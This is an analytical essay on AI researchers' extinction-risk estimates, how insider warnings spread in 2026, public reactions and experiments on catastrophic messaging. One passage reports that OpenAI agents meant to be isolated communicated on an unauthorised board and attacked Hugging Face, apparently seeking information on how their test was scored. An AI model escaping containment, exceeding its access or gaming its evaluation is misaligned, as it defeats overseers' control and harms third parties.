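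It is also unclear which catastrophe the respondents had in mind. The direct questions cover permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and AI Impacts concedes that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the total probability. Reports that "researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction" therefore misstate the result.

### Who answered and who declined

About 85% of the researchers contacted in 2023 did not take part, and the results would be skewed if their views differed from those of the people who did. One of them was Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he read the questions and declined because he thought they were written from the point of view of people who already believe in existential risk. If many sceptics also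 declined, the published figures are too high.

AI Impacts has fairly good evidence that concern about extinction didn't much affect who responded to its survey. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and offered payment, so most people who ignored the email didn't know that extinction would come up. Only about 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. Of those who answered at least one, 95% reached the end.

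Respondents who were already deeply worried about AI don't seem to explain the result either. About 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Among people who had given the subject little or very little thought, the median was still 5%.

That last check makes it unlikely that activists inflated the median, but it also means that people who could hardly remember thinking about the question gave the same answer as everyone else. For them, 5% was presumably a guess. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, have had limited exposure to the main ideas of AI safety research. Knowing how to train a model is relevant to judging whether AI will escape human control, but it doesn't replace studying that question.

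### Forecasts that nobody can check

Nobody can check forecasts of human extinction the way meteorologists can check forecasts of a 5% chance of rain, by looking back over a thousand of them and counting how often it rained. If humanity is still here in 2100, that outcome will be consistent with forecasts of 0.01%, 5% and 40%.

Some of the researchers' other forecasts have turned out to be far too slow. In 2023 their combined forecast gave AI an even chance of proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals within 22 years, and of solving long-standing problems, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27. AI had done both by November 2026, which suggests that the researchers' distant dates for other abilities shouldn't be very reassuring. It is harder to infer whether they were also wrong about danger. Faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe, but a person can misjudge how quickly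 a technology will develop and still be right about its effects.

### Why only 3% named existential risk as their main worry

In a University College London (UCL) survey, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who answered it, 3.4% mentioned existential risk. More mentioned malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, called the result a "clear corrective to the media hype" in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*

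Nature covered the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues on 21 April 2026. Six days later, Intelligibberish published a blog post titled *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). The title is wrong because O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers for a single worry, and a researcher whose main worry is misinformation may also worry about the apocalypse.

A hypothetical respondent, Maria, builds translation software at a university and takes part in both surveys. When the Berkeley team asks her for the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment, she considers how little anyone knows about future systems and enters 5%. When the London team asks what worries her most, she remembers the fake videos that circulated before her country's last election. She is certain there will be more, so she writes "misinformation". These answers don't contradict each other. If every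 respondent were like Maria, the median in the first survey would be 5%, and nobody in the second would name existential risk as their main worry. Conversely, a colleague who puts extinction at 1% but thinks it incomparably worse than anything else would count towards the 3% while pulling the median down.

Many real researchers seem to resemble Maria. In the 2023 survey that produced the 5% median, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and 73% thought the same about AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses.

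Still, Maria's answers are a little strange, like those of the voters in The Argument's poll who thought extinction was likely but didn't list AI among their top issues. The 3% doesn't refute the 5%, but it is some evidence that researchers aren't firmly committed to the 5%.

The 3% also depends on how the London team sorted the answers. It put "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) in separate categories. Adding those to existential risk gives 12%, more than any single category on the list. That total overstates how many people fear extinction, because one answer could fall into as many as three categories and some of these answers concerned milder problems. But 3.4% is probably the lowest defensible count. Researchers who think artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches humans across most kinds of thinking) is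 inevitable were more likely to worry most about existential risk or alignment (5%) than those who don't (1%).

O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts, the Berkeley group, which focuses on existential risk, treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that asking for probabilities hides how varied their concerns are. AI Impacts objects that the London survey had a response rate of only 4%. O'Donovan and colleagues give 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 responses they analysed come to 4.3% of the people they invited. Neither sample reliably shows exactly what AI researchers as a whole think.

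The London answers were also older than the headlines of 2026 implied: they were almost two years old when Nature covered the survey. Tech Brew (2025) pointed out when the first results came out that the team had asked its questions before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The answers also predate the escape of OpenAI's agents from their test environment.

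### What researchers and laboratory staff said in 2026

AI researchers' support for slowing AI development has probably grown since 2023. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% preferred faster progress. The questions differed, so the size of the change is uncertain.

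Staff at the leading laboratories have been more outspoken. "Pacing the Frontier", the July statement, had more than 1,200 signatures by Nolan's count and more than 1,100 by Lichtenberg's, an impressive number for a statement that could slow the signatories' employers down. But it was not a survey, so it doesn't show what the employees who didn't sign think. They may have disagreed, feared for their careers or never seen it. The statement also contains no estimate of the risk, and a person could reasonably want an emergency brake whether they put the danger at 1% or 50%.

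Evan Hubinger gave an estimate of more than 10% in September. According to Lichtenberg, two other safety researchers at Anthropic, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

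Hubinger's 10% differs from the researchers' median of 5% by much more than a factor of two, because his estimate covers literal extinction within ten years, while theirs covers a century or more and includes outcomes in which people survive. Published P(doom) figures often differ in this way. Geoffrey Hinton's 10% to 20% refers to an AI-driven catastrophe, and CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported Hubinger's estimate with the word "could", which makes it sound weaker. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) adds that a P(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a laboratory, while to outsiders it sounds like an aircraft maker's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance of disaster.

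These insiders work with models that the public hasn't seen, and they know what their companies have and haven't prepared. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan yet for controlling superintelligence is probably more valuable than his 10% estimate, because he is in a position to know whether a plan exists and the statement embarrasses his employer. His access helps less with the estimate, which rests on a judgment about technology that doesn't exist yet.

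Self-selection is a serious problem with the percentages. People who think AI might kill everyone are more likely to go into alignment research, so the typical alignment researcher would be worried even if the danger were small. Bias can also lower the percentages, because people who think the work is too dangerous may refuse to join a laboratory, and those who do join have salaries and shares that depend on its success. The broader surveys don't suggest that working in industry makes researchers much more afraid. Karanam found that about the same share of researchers named existential risk in industry as in universities, and that industry researchers were more likely to say the public worries too much. But most people in industry don't work on the most advanced models, and these answers date from 2024.

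Evidence from outside the laboratories is mixed. The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, most respondents expected AGI-like systems within a few years, and a sizeable minority feared that AI would slip out of human control. These practitioners don't build AI or work in alignment, so the self-selection of alignment researchers can't explain their answers, though they may have picked up the worry from public warnings.

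Experts can disagree widely about existential risk even when they want the same things. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, puts it at effectively zero. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into separate premises. LeCun and Yampolskiy both regarded extinction as unacceptable and agreed about what current AI can do, but they disagreed about how quickly AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from a failure. Across the podcast, too, arguments about existential risk diverged mainly over forecasts and over what causes what. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and people don't always say what they think in public. If the finding is right, new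 evidence could in principle narrow the gap, though an earlier project that brought opposing experts together for months produced little convergence.

### Experts and the public on the same questions

Experts are nearly always more optimistic about AI than the public when asked the same questions. O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers some of the questions from a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics. Only 9% of the researchers thought the risks of AI outweigh its benefits, compared with 28% of the public. Fewer than 1% of the researchers thought that AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public.

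AI researchers and the public agreed much more about AI's harms than about its benefits. Both groups chose disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime as the top three harms. The researchers came from around the world and answered a year later than the public, so small differences between the groups mean little. But the gap on benefits was large, at 35 points, and researchers seem to expect far more good to come of AI than the public does.

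In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) compared the two groups in more detail at RWTH Aachen University in Germany. They wrote 71 short scenarios, from "AI creates many jobs" to "AI considers humans as a threat", and had 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic experts each rate a random 15 of them. Overall, the experts thought the scenarios more likely to happen, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. The experts also gave risk less weight relative to benefit when judging whether a development was good or bad. Each scenario had only about 25 expert ratings, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the result for any one scenario.

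People can be optimistic about AI and still fear it. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey by Bao and others that sorted 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the public by how they saw AI's risks and benefits. About 41% of the scientists expected both to be high, compared with 21% of the public. Experts can therefore support AI research and also want strict rules without being inconsistent. A Pew Research Center comparison found that experts and the public both wanted more regulation.

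These studies asked about AI in general, and comparing the two groups on extinction itself is harder. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used an adapted version of the Berkeley team's question to survey the audience at a Harvard event before it began. The mean answer was 50.5%, compared with the researchers' 16.2%, but people who choose to attend an event about AI and extinction are not typical of the public, which probably explains most of the difference. The polls do allow a rough comparison. In 2023 only one researcher in ten put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome at 25% or more, whereas 27% of American voters in The Argument's 2026 poll called extinction by AI likely. Unless researchers have become far more pessimistic since 2023, or voters use "likely" for chances well below 25%, the public is more pessimistic than researchers about extinction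 too.

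## Which warnings spread and what people did about them

People inside AI companies have given much the same warning several times since 2023, to audiences of very different sizes. This makes the record a rough natural experiment. If a warning spread in 2026 and a similar one didn't in 2024, something that changed in between may be the reason. The comparison is rough because the wording and the people giving the warnings also changed.

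### Three resignations and their audiences

Jan Leike led OpenAI's work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, until he resigned in May 2024. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported his complaint. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, left on 9 February 2026 and wrote that the "world is in peril". Jacob Coxon posted his thread on 8 September. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model.

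| Post | Views | When counted |
|---|---|---|
| Leike, May 2024 | 6.1 million | no date given |
| Sharma, February 2026 | about 1 million | the same afternoon |
| Coxon's opening post, September 2026 | 169 million | five days later |
| Coxon's post about extinction, September 2026 | 24.1 million | within two days |

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) put Coxon's total at over 115 million on 9 September, and the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge put it at 140 million shortly afterwards. The technology blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, reported 169 million on 13 September, and a copy of the post in Osterhout (2026), *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*, shows the same number.

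The two smaller figures are less reliable. Lichtenberg gives the 6.1 million for Leike. paddo gives 6 million but also cites Fortune, which published Lichtenberg's article, so this is probably not a separate count. The one million for Sharma is an early count. Particle.news' *Anthropic Safeguards Research Lead Resigns With Public Warning* attributes it to Forbes and dates it to the afternoon of the resignation, while Lichtenberg says reaching a million took 48 hours. Sharma's final total was probably higher, so it would be wrong to say Coxon's post did 169 times as well.

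The view count can also exceed the number of people who saw a post, because X counts a view when the post appears on someone's screen and one person can account for several. The opening post accuses OpenAI and Anthropic of racing to superintelligence and gambling with lives, but it doesn't mention extinction. Coxon's statement that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" came in the third post, which had 24.1 million views on 10 September according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026). That is still about four times Leike's audience, and news reports spread the claim further.

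Leike's post criticised one employer's priorities, so Lichtenberg exaggerates in calling it "nearly identical" to Coxon's. Sharma's letter was cryptic, and Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the 'world is in peril'* reported that it concerned a series of crises, including AI. Coxon's message was much easier to grasp and repeat. The AI researcher Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, thinks this mattered, because fear is the simplest story and people can't look away from it. Some of the difference in reach may therefore come from the apocalyptic framing. But Geoffrey Hinton had been nearly as blunt in 2023, with a far bigger reputation, so the framing can't be the whole explanation.

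### Why Coxon's warning spread

According to paddo, Coxon's thread spread mostly because of the replies. When earlier researchers resigned, their colleagues mostly kept quiet, and outsiders could dismiss one departing employee more easily than senior people who were staying. This time, Evan Hubinger endorsed the thread within an hour and a half, judging by the time codes in X's links. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team according to Fortune (2026), wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and that more senior employees are generally more concerned. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution".

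Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising its value. He still owns shares in OpenAI. The loss of his Anthropic shares makes the charge of a marketing stunt less plausible, though few of the people who saw the first post can have known about it.

Endorsement by insiders was evidently not enough on its own to produce a strong political response. Over a thousand insiders had endorsed "Pacing the Frontier" in July, including Pachocki and some of Anthropic's founders, but Lichtenberg found that it drew a far weaker political response than the thread. It was a milder text, so endorsement may still have helped a blunter one. People may also have noticed the thread's endorsements partly because it had already spread widely.

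By September the public had also seen AI agents get out of control. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to isolate had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about how their test was scored. Coxon called the attack a warning shot, and Lambert thinks it was one of the events that made people outside the industry wonder whether they should care about AI.

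The timing fits, since Sharma resigned five months before the incident and Coxon seven weeks after it. But "Pacing the Frontier" didn't spread in the same way, even though it appeared only a week after OpenAI's disclosure. The incident may have made people more receptive to warnings without making every warning spread.

Lichtenberg puts more weight on data centres. Hardly anyone campaigned against them in 2023 and 2024. Three separate opinion trackers found that majorities of Americans first opposed them in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices. The Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict construction. Coxon was therefore addressing many people who already disliked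 AI companies.

The backlash against data centres could plausibly have prepared the audience for Coxon's thread, but the only evidence is that the backlash came first. People angry about their electricity bills don't necessarily care about superintelligence. If the backlash did prepare the audience, the thread should have spread fastest where people were fighting data centres, and nobody has shown that it did.

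Luck is hard to rule out as a reason the thread spread. It was Coxon's first post on X, according to The Algorithmic Bridge, so he had no established following there. But the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the thread, and three accounts devoted to AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes, paddo reports. Lambert suspects that Coxon had asked safety groups for support beforehand, which is normal practice. On the same day, Joe Rogan's podcast released an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher who warns about AI. Such preparation can explain a good first hour, but it doesn't explain the more than 115 million views the thread had by the next day. Lambert believes nobody involved, including Coxon, expected that many.

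All of these explanations fit because people thought of them after seeing the thread spread. One runaway success and a handful of more ordinary cases are too few to show which explanations are right. Most likely, the incident and the backlash had left a large audience ready for a warning by September, and preparation, plain wording and luck decided which warning reached it. Later resignations could test this. The state of public opinion would look more important if several of them also drew huge audiences, and luck would look more important if none did.

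### How an availability cascade works

Lichtenberg also offers a less flattering explanation, the availability cascade, an idea from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. It is a chain reaction in which a belief seems more and more plausible because people keep hearing it. It relies on the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind.

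Suppose a woman posts that the tap water in her town made her son ill. Her neighbours remember the post when their own children have stomach aches, and some of them post too. A man who has just moved there sees forty such posts and takes them for forty pieces of evidence, although most of the writers only suspected the water because of the first post. He starts buying bottled water and tells his colleagues why. People who doubt the story keep quiet because they don't want to seem callous about sick children. The local paper then reports that the town is worried about its water, and more parents think of the water when a child falls ill.

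The sequence would be the same whether or not the water was contaminated. The neighbours would post for the same reasons, and the newcomer would draw the same conclusion from the same forty posts. Only a laboratory test would show whether the water was contaminated. A cascade can therefore amplify a true warning as easily as a false one, so neither the 169 million views nor calling the episode a cascade is evidence of whether Coxon was right.

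Doubts about Coxon reached fewer people than his warning did. The political scientist Ian Bremmer replied that he was surprised Coxon could be so sure "after six weeks on the job". (Coxon told Axios it was four months.) The copy of Bremmer's reply in Osterhout shows 20,300 views, about one for every 8,000 views of Coxon's post, so most people who saw the warning never saw the reply. This doesn't mean anyone suppressed the criticism, since replies nearly always get far fewer views than the posts they answer.

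Unlike the newcomer, Hubinger and Marks already worked on the problem and say they already believed in the danger. paddo calls what they did a preference cascade, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's term, in which people voice a belief they had kept private once enough others have voiced it. Coxon had written that executives choose sensible phrasing for the press and express fear in private. A preference cascade changes only what people say publicly, while an availability cascade also changes what they believe. Worry in anonymous polls should therefore barely move in the first case and rise in the second. Polls suggest that worry rose modestly that summer and early autumn, which could reflect some of each.

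Still, the insiders may have reached their shared view less independently than it seems. Lambert thinks that Coxon was sincere and that many employees share his views, but also that people at the leading laboratories, especially Anthropic, work with a "religious energy" that distorts their forecasts. Lambert considers complete extinction too improbable to be worth discussing, but takes AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure seriously. Employees who hear the same fears from colleagues every day could be in a small cascade of their own. However, they also see unreleased models and failed safety tests that Lambert doesn't, so the criticism makes their agreement weaker evidence, but still evidence.

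### Searches and news coverage

Before 2026, the warnings had little visible effect on what people searched for online. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, then rose when newspapers reported on suicides that families blamed on AI chatbots.

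Those results suggest that a teenager's death made people curious about regulation after three years of extinction warnings had not. But search-trend services usually show popularity relative to the busiest moment in the period, so "near zero" can still mean many searches if a later peak was much higher. A frightened person might also type "will AI kill us" rather than "AI extinction". Trippenbach and colleagues wrote the paper to argue for framing AI risk around concrete harms, and their data end before the incidents of 2026.

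They also explain the response to the suicides by the availability heuristic, and accept that such stories can make these deaths seem more common than they are. Warnings about concrete harms can set off cascades as warnings about extinction can, and probably do so more easily, because people can picture the harms. A campaigner who switches from extinction to chatbots and children may gain attention without making the public's sense of risk more accurate.

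News coverage also focused more on other risks than on extinction. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language articles about AI published by national news outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to list every negative effect mentioned in 16,312 articles, then sorted the resulting 47,731 effects into six groups. Existential risks came fifth, behind societal risks, risks to legal rights, unsafe content and effects on people's thinking, in that order, and ahead of environmental risks.

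Journalists evidently kept writing about AI's present harms in large numbers after the extinction statement. This is some evidence against the claim, made by critics such as Emily Bender, that the statement drew attention away from those harms, though journalists might have written even more without it. The count also gives a passing mention the same weight as a front-page story, and the researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, largely because of paywalls.

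Concern about losing control of AI appeared in newspapers long before ChatGPT. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) cite an analysis of 30 years of New York Times coverage, which found that this concern grew alongside hopes for benefits such as better healthcare. Their own study combined millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts from 2018 to 2024 with 57 interviews of AI professionals. They identified a central dispute over whether to slow AI down or speed it up, so people were arguing about the pace of AI well before Coxon raised the issue.

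### Protests and petitions

Most people who saw Coxon's thread did not visibly respond. The opening post had 169 million views, 791,000 likes and 164,000 reposts, or about one like for every 214 views and one repost for every thousand. Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* that Coxon had failed to say what anyone was supposed to do. This is slightly unfair. Coxon gave readers outside the laboratories nothing to do, but he supported agreements between American laboratories to pace development, said that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models, and urged laboratory researchers to call for different conditions.

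Dario Amodei, Coxon's former chief executive, was one of the people best placed to act. On 12 September he published an essay calling for slower, more careful development, and the next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". paddo compared Amodei's text with Coxon's and concluded that they agree about the danger but not the remedy, because Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training. In paddo's view Amodei's agreement "changed nothing", but paddo wrote that on the day of the interview, when it was too early to know.

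Street protests about extinction have been small. About 300 people attended the London demonstration held in February 2026 by PauseAI, the largest international group campaigning on the issue, and it was the group's biggest up to then. Opposition to data centres has drawn far more people. More than 800 community groups in 49 American states oppose them, and some towns have moved public meetings outdoors because the halls were too small. In one small Pennsylvania town, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a proposed data centre, and the project did not go ahead. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026, according to a count cited by Lichtenberg.

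Joining a demonstration takes much more time than signing a petition, so the 300 protesters are not directly comparable with the 1,800 signatures on the Pennsylvania petition. The extinction campaigners do well when petitions are compared with each other. The Future of Life Institute's call for a ban on superintelligence has more than 134,000 signatures, but the institute collected them from around the world with famous names attached, while the Pennsylvania petitioners had one small town to draw on.

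People also have a much better chance of stopping a data centre than of stopping superintelligence. A resident who opposes a data centre can speak to the local officials who will decide, while someone who fears superintelligence has to influence several rich companies and at least two governments. A person could think extinction far worse than a nearby data centre and still reasonably spend their time campaigning against the data centre. Low turnout is therefore weak evidence that people don't believe the warnings. The London march also took place before the Hugging Face incident and Coxon's resignation, so it can't show how people responded to either.

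### Attacks and what is known about motives

In April 2026 a man threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and then tried to break into OpenAI's headquarters. *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) reports that the suspect had earlier told podcast journalists that AI "would likely lead to the end of the human race". He also had a manifesto that described how AI would destroy humanity and listed AI executives to kill. Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, argues that apocalyptic talk may be making such violence worse and asks AI leaders to avoid it.

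If Abrams' account is right, the suspect's belief is well documented, because he stated it before the attack and again in writing. The source of the belief is much less clear. Abrams doesn't trace it to any particular warning, and the suspect could have picked it up from a chief executive's testimony, an online forum or his own reading. The claim that the belief made him violent is a further inference, because without it he might have turned violent over another cause. The claim that calmer language from AI leaders would have stopped him is pure conjecture.

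Abrams' other cases add only a little. Abrams writes that the leader of the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, came to see AI as a threat to humanity and embraced violence to stop it. But Abrams doesn't connect any of the deaths to an attempt to stop AI. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, sent bombs for nearly 20 years in a campaign against modern technology, decades before AI companies began warning about their own products. The comparisons with Islamic State and far-right groups show that violent movements often use apocalyptic ideas, but not how often people with such ideas turn violent.

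It must be extremely rare for such beliefs to lead to violence. Abrams cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans believed they were living in the end times. If The Argument's poll is right that 27% of voters think AI is likely to cause extinction, then tens of millions of Americans hold roughly the suspect's belief, and almost none of them have attacked anyone. But this doesn't show that the warnings are harmless. If alarming language pushed one believer in ten million towards violence, it would cause several attacks, and no poll or experiment could detect so small an effect.

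But it is hard to ask people to tone down their warnings, because much of the language Abrams objects to comes from heads of technology companies. They include Altman, the target of the April attack, who told a Senate hearing that the technology could "go quite wrong". Abrams also thinks these leaders must be open about the risks, so the request is about tone and evidence. Amodei has asked for the same sobriety. MIRI wants the danger stated in full and would presumably resist any softening.

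The warnings give a would-be attacker little reason to think that violence would work. Coxon describes companies in a race, each convinced that the others will carry on regardless. If that is true, the race would continue even if someone harmed an executive. Coxon and MIRI instead ask for agreements and bans, which only companies and governments can deliver. A frightened attacker may not follow the argument that far, but people who issue warnings could explain more often and more plainly why violence would not work.

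## What catastrophic messages do to beliefs in randomised experiments

Polls suggest that worry about extinction rose modestly in the summer or early autumn of 2026, but they can't show whether warnings caused the rise. People who read Jacob Coxon's thread were probably more worried than people who didn't. That would be true even if the thread changed nobody's mind, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to come across such threads.

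A randomised experiment avoids this problem because readers don't choose what they read. Suppose researchers recruit 2,000 people and toss a coin for each to decide whether that person reads an extinction warning or nothing. Each group will include about half of the people who were already worried, half of the Republicans and half of the programmers. The groups will also be roughly balanced on traits that nobody thought to measure. If the readers then rate the danger at 3.3 out of 5 on average and the others at 3.0, researchers can calculate how often chance alone would produce a gap that large. The warning probably caused the gap if chance would almost never produce it.

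### Extinction headlines and concern about present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, reported three such experiments in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They tested whether warnings of extinction make people care less about harms such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. They preregistered all three experiments, publicly fixing their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans, for a total of 10,800. All participants came from Prolific, a website for paid studies, and nobody took part twice.

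Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines and the opening lines of the stories. One group read about AI's existential threats, another about its immediate harms and the third about its benefits. The fourth, a control group, read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ in topic but not in style.

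In the first experiment, participants rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this question might mix up an outcome's probability with its severity, so they added separate ratings of likelihood within ten years and of impact if the outcome occurred. The third experiment used all three measures. The table shows the effect of the existential headlines, with an asterisk marking results that stayed statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

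| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| The same (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| The same (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate risks (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

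The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. Even if no headline had any effect, three or four of the 69 tests would probably look significant by chance.

The existential headlines made catastrophe seem more possible. The average rating rose by 0.28 on a five-point scale, as it would if 28 of every 100 readers moved up one point and the rest didn't move. The effect is modest, but participants read only five headlines. The result supports the claim that alarming messages raise worry, at least for a few minutes.

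The headlines mostly didn't make present harms seem less serious. Six of the seven results are positive, although only one is statistically secure. The third experiment is also precise enough to rule out a large distraction effect. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the largest plausible fall in any of its ten-point ratings of present harms is about 0.2 points.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which is consistent with distraction. After reading about extinction, people thought that present harms would matter less if they happened. The result only just missed statistical significance after the correction. It didn't reappear in the third experiment, which had more participants but no British ones, and asked everyone to rate all the statements instead of one. The two results differ by more than would usually happen by chance, so the format or the British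 participants may have made a difference. Hoes and Gilardi are right that the evidence for distraction is inconsistent, but they gave their paper a stronger title than their results justify.

In the third experiment, participants also thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. Gilardi concluded in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that people are "much more worried" about present risks. But participants rated likelihood and impact rather than worry, and their impact ratings were about equal for the two kinds of risk. YouGov's 2026 poll did ask about concern, and it also found that people worry more about other effects of AI than about extinction.

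The samples were politically balanced, but the article doesn't report separate effects for Democrats and Republicans. An average rise of 0.28 could mean that both parties' supporters moved by that much, or that one side moved by 0.56 and the other not at all. The second possibility would be the beginning of issue polarisation. Other experimenters have tested political narratives about AI directly.

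### The distraction argument, premise by premise

A *Nature* editorial in June 2023 urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", in words that *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes. Set out in full, the argument has a starting premise and four ways in which attention to extinction could harm work on present problems:

1. Warnings of extinction draw attention to existential risk.
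2. People who hear them become less concerned about present harms.
3. Funders and young researchers move from present harms to existential risk.
4. Legislators spend their limited time on future systems instead of existing ones.
5. AI companies gain influence over the debate and steer it away from the products they already sell.

The conclusion is that less gets done about present harms. Any one of the last four premises could support it without the other three.

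Hoes and Gilardi tested the premise about public concern, and their results count against it. They didn't test the premises about funding, legislators or companies. A foundation can redirect its grants, or a senator can change the subject of a hearing, even if voters stay just as worried about biased algorithms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, interprets the experiments in the same way. It treats them as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether funding and regulatory attention are diverted.

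The complaint about funding is partly about organisation. According to *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), people who work on AI ethics see the alignment camp as better coordinated and better at recruiting college students and getting sympathetic people into influential positions. Some people in the alignment camp dispute that they have more resources.

AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* makes the argument about companies. Its evidence includes lists of AI risks in a 2016 American government document and a 2021 European Commission document, neither of which mentioned societal collapse. By September 2023, the Commission's president was repeating the words of the extinction statement. This is decent evidence that the warnings reached officials, but weak evidence that companies planned this or that officials lost interest in other harms.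 AI itself had also changed a great deal since 2021.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found most of the institutional side of the argument unsupported. Critics say that talk of extinction attracts investment by making AI sound powerful. Swoboda and colleagues think the release of ChatGPT explains both the warnings and the growth in funding for generative AI, which rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. They attribute AI executives' influence to the wealth and power they already had, and point out that tobacco and energy executives used theirs to play down dangers. A company that talked up extinction to avoid regulation would also risk frightening legislators into regulating it more.

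On legislators' time, Swoboda and colleagues observe that California's governor signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047, the bill aimed at catastrophe. A government can therefore deal with present harms while it debates future ones, but this example doesn't show how many more bills on present harms California would have passed if nobody had been working on SB 1047.

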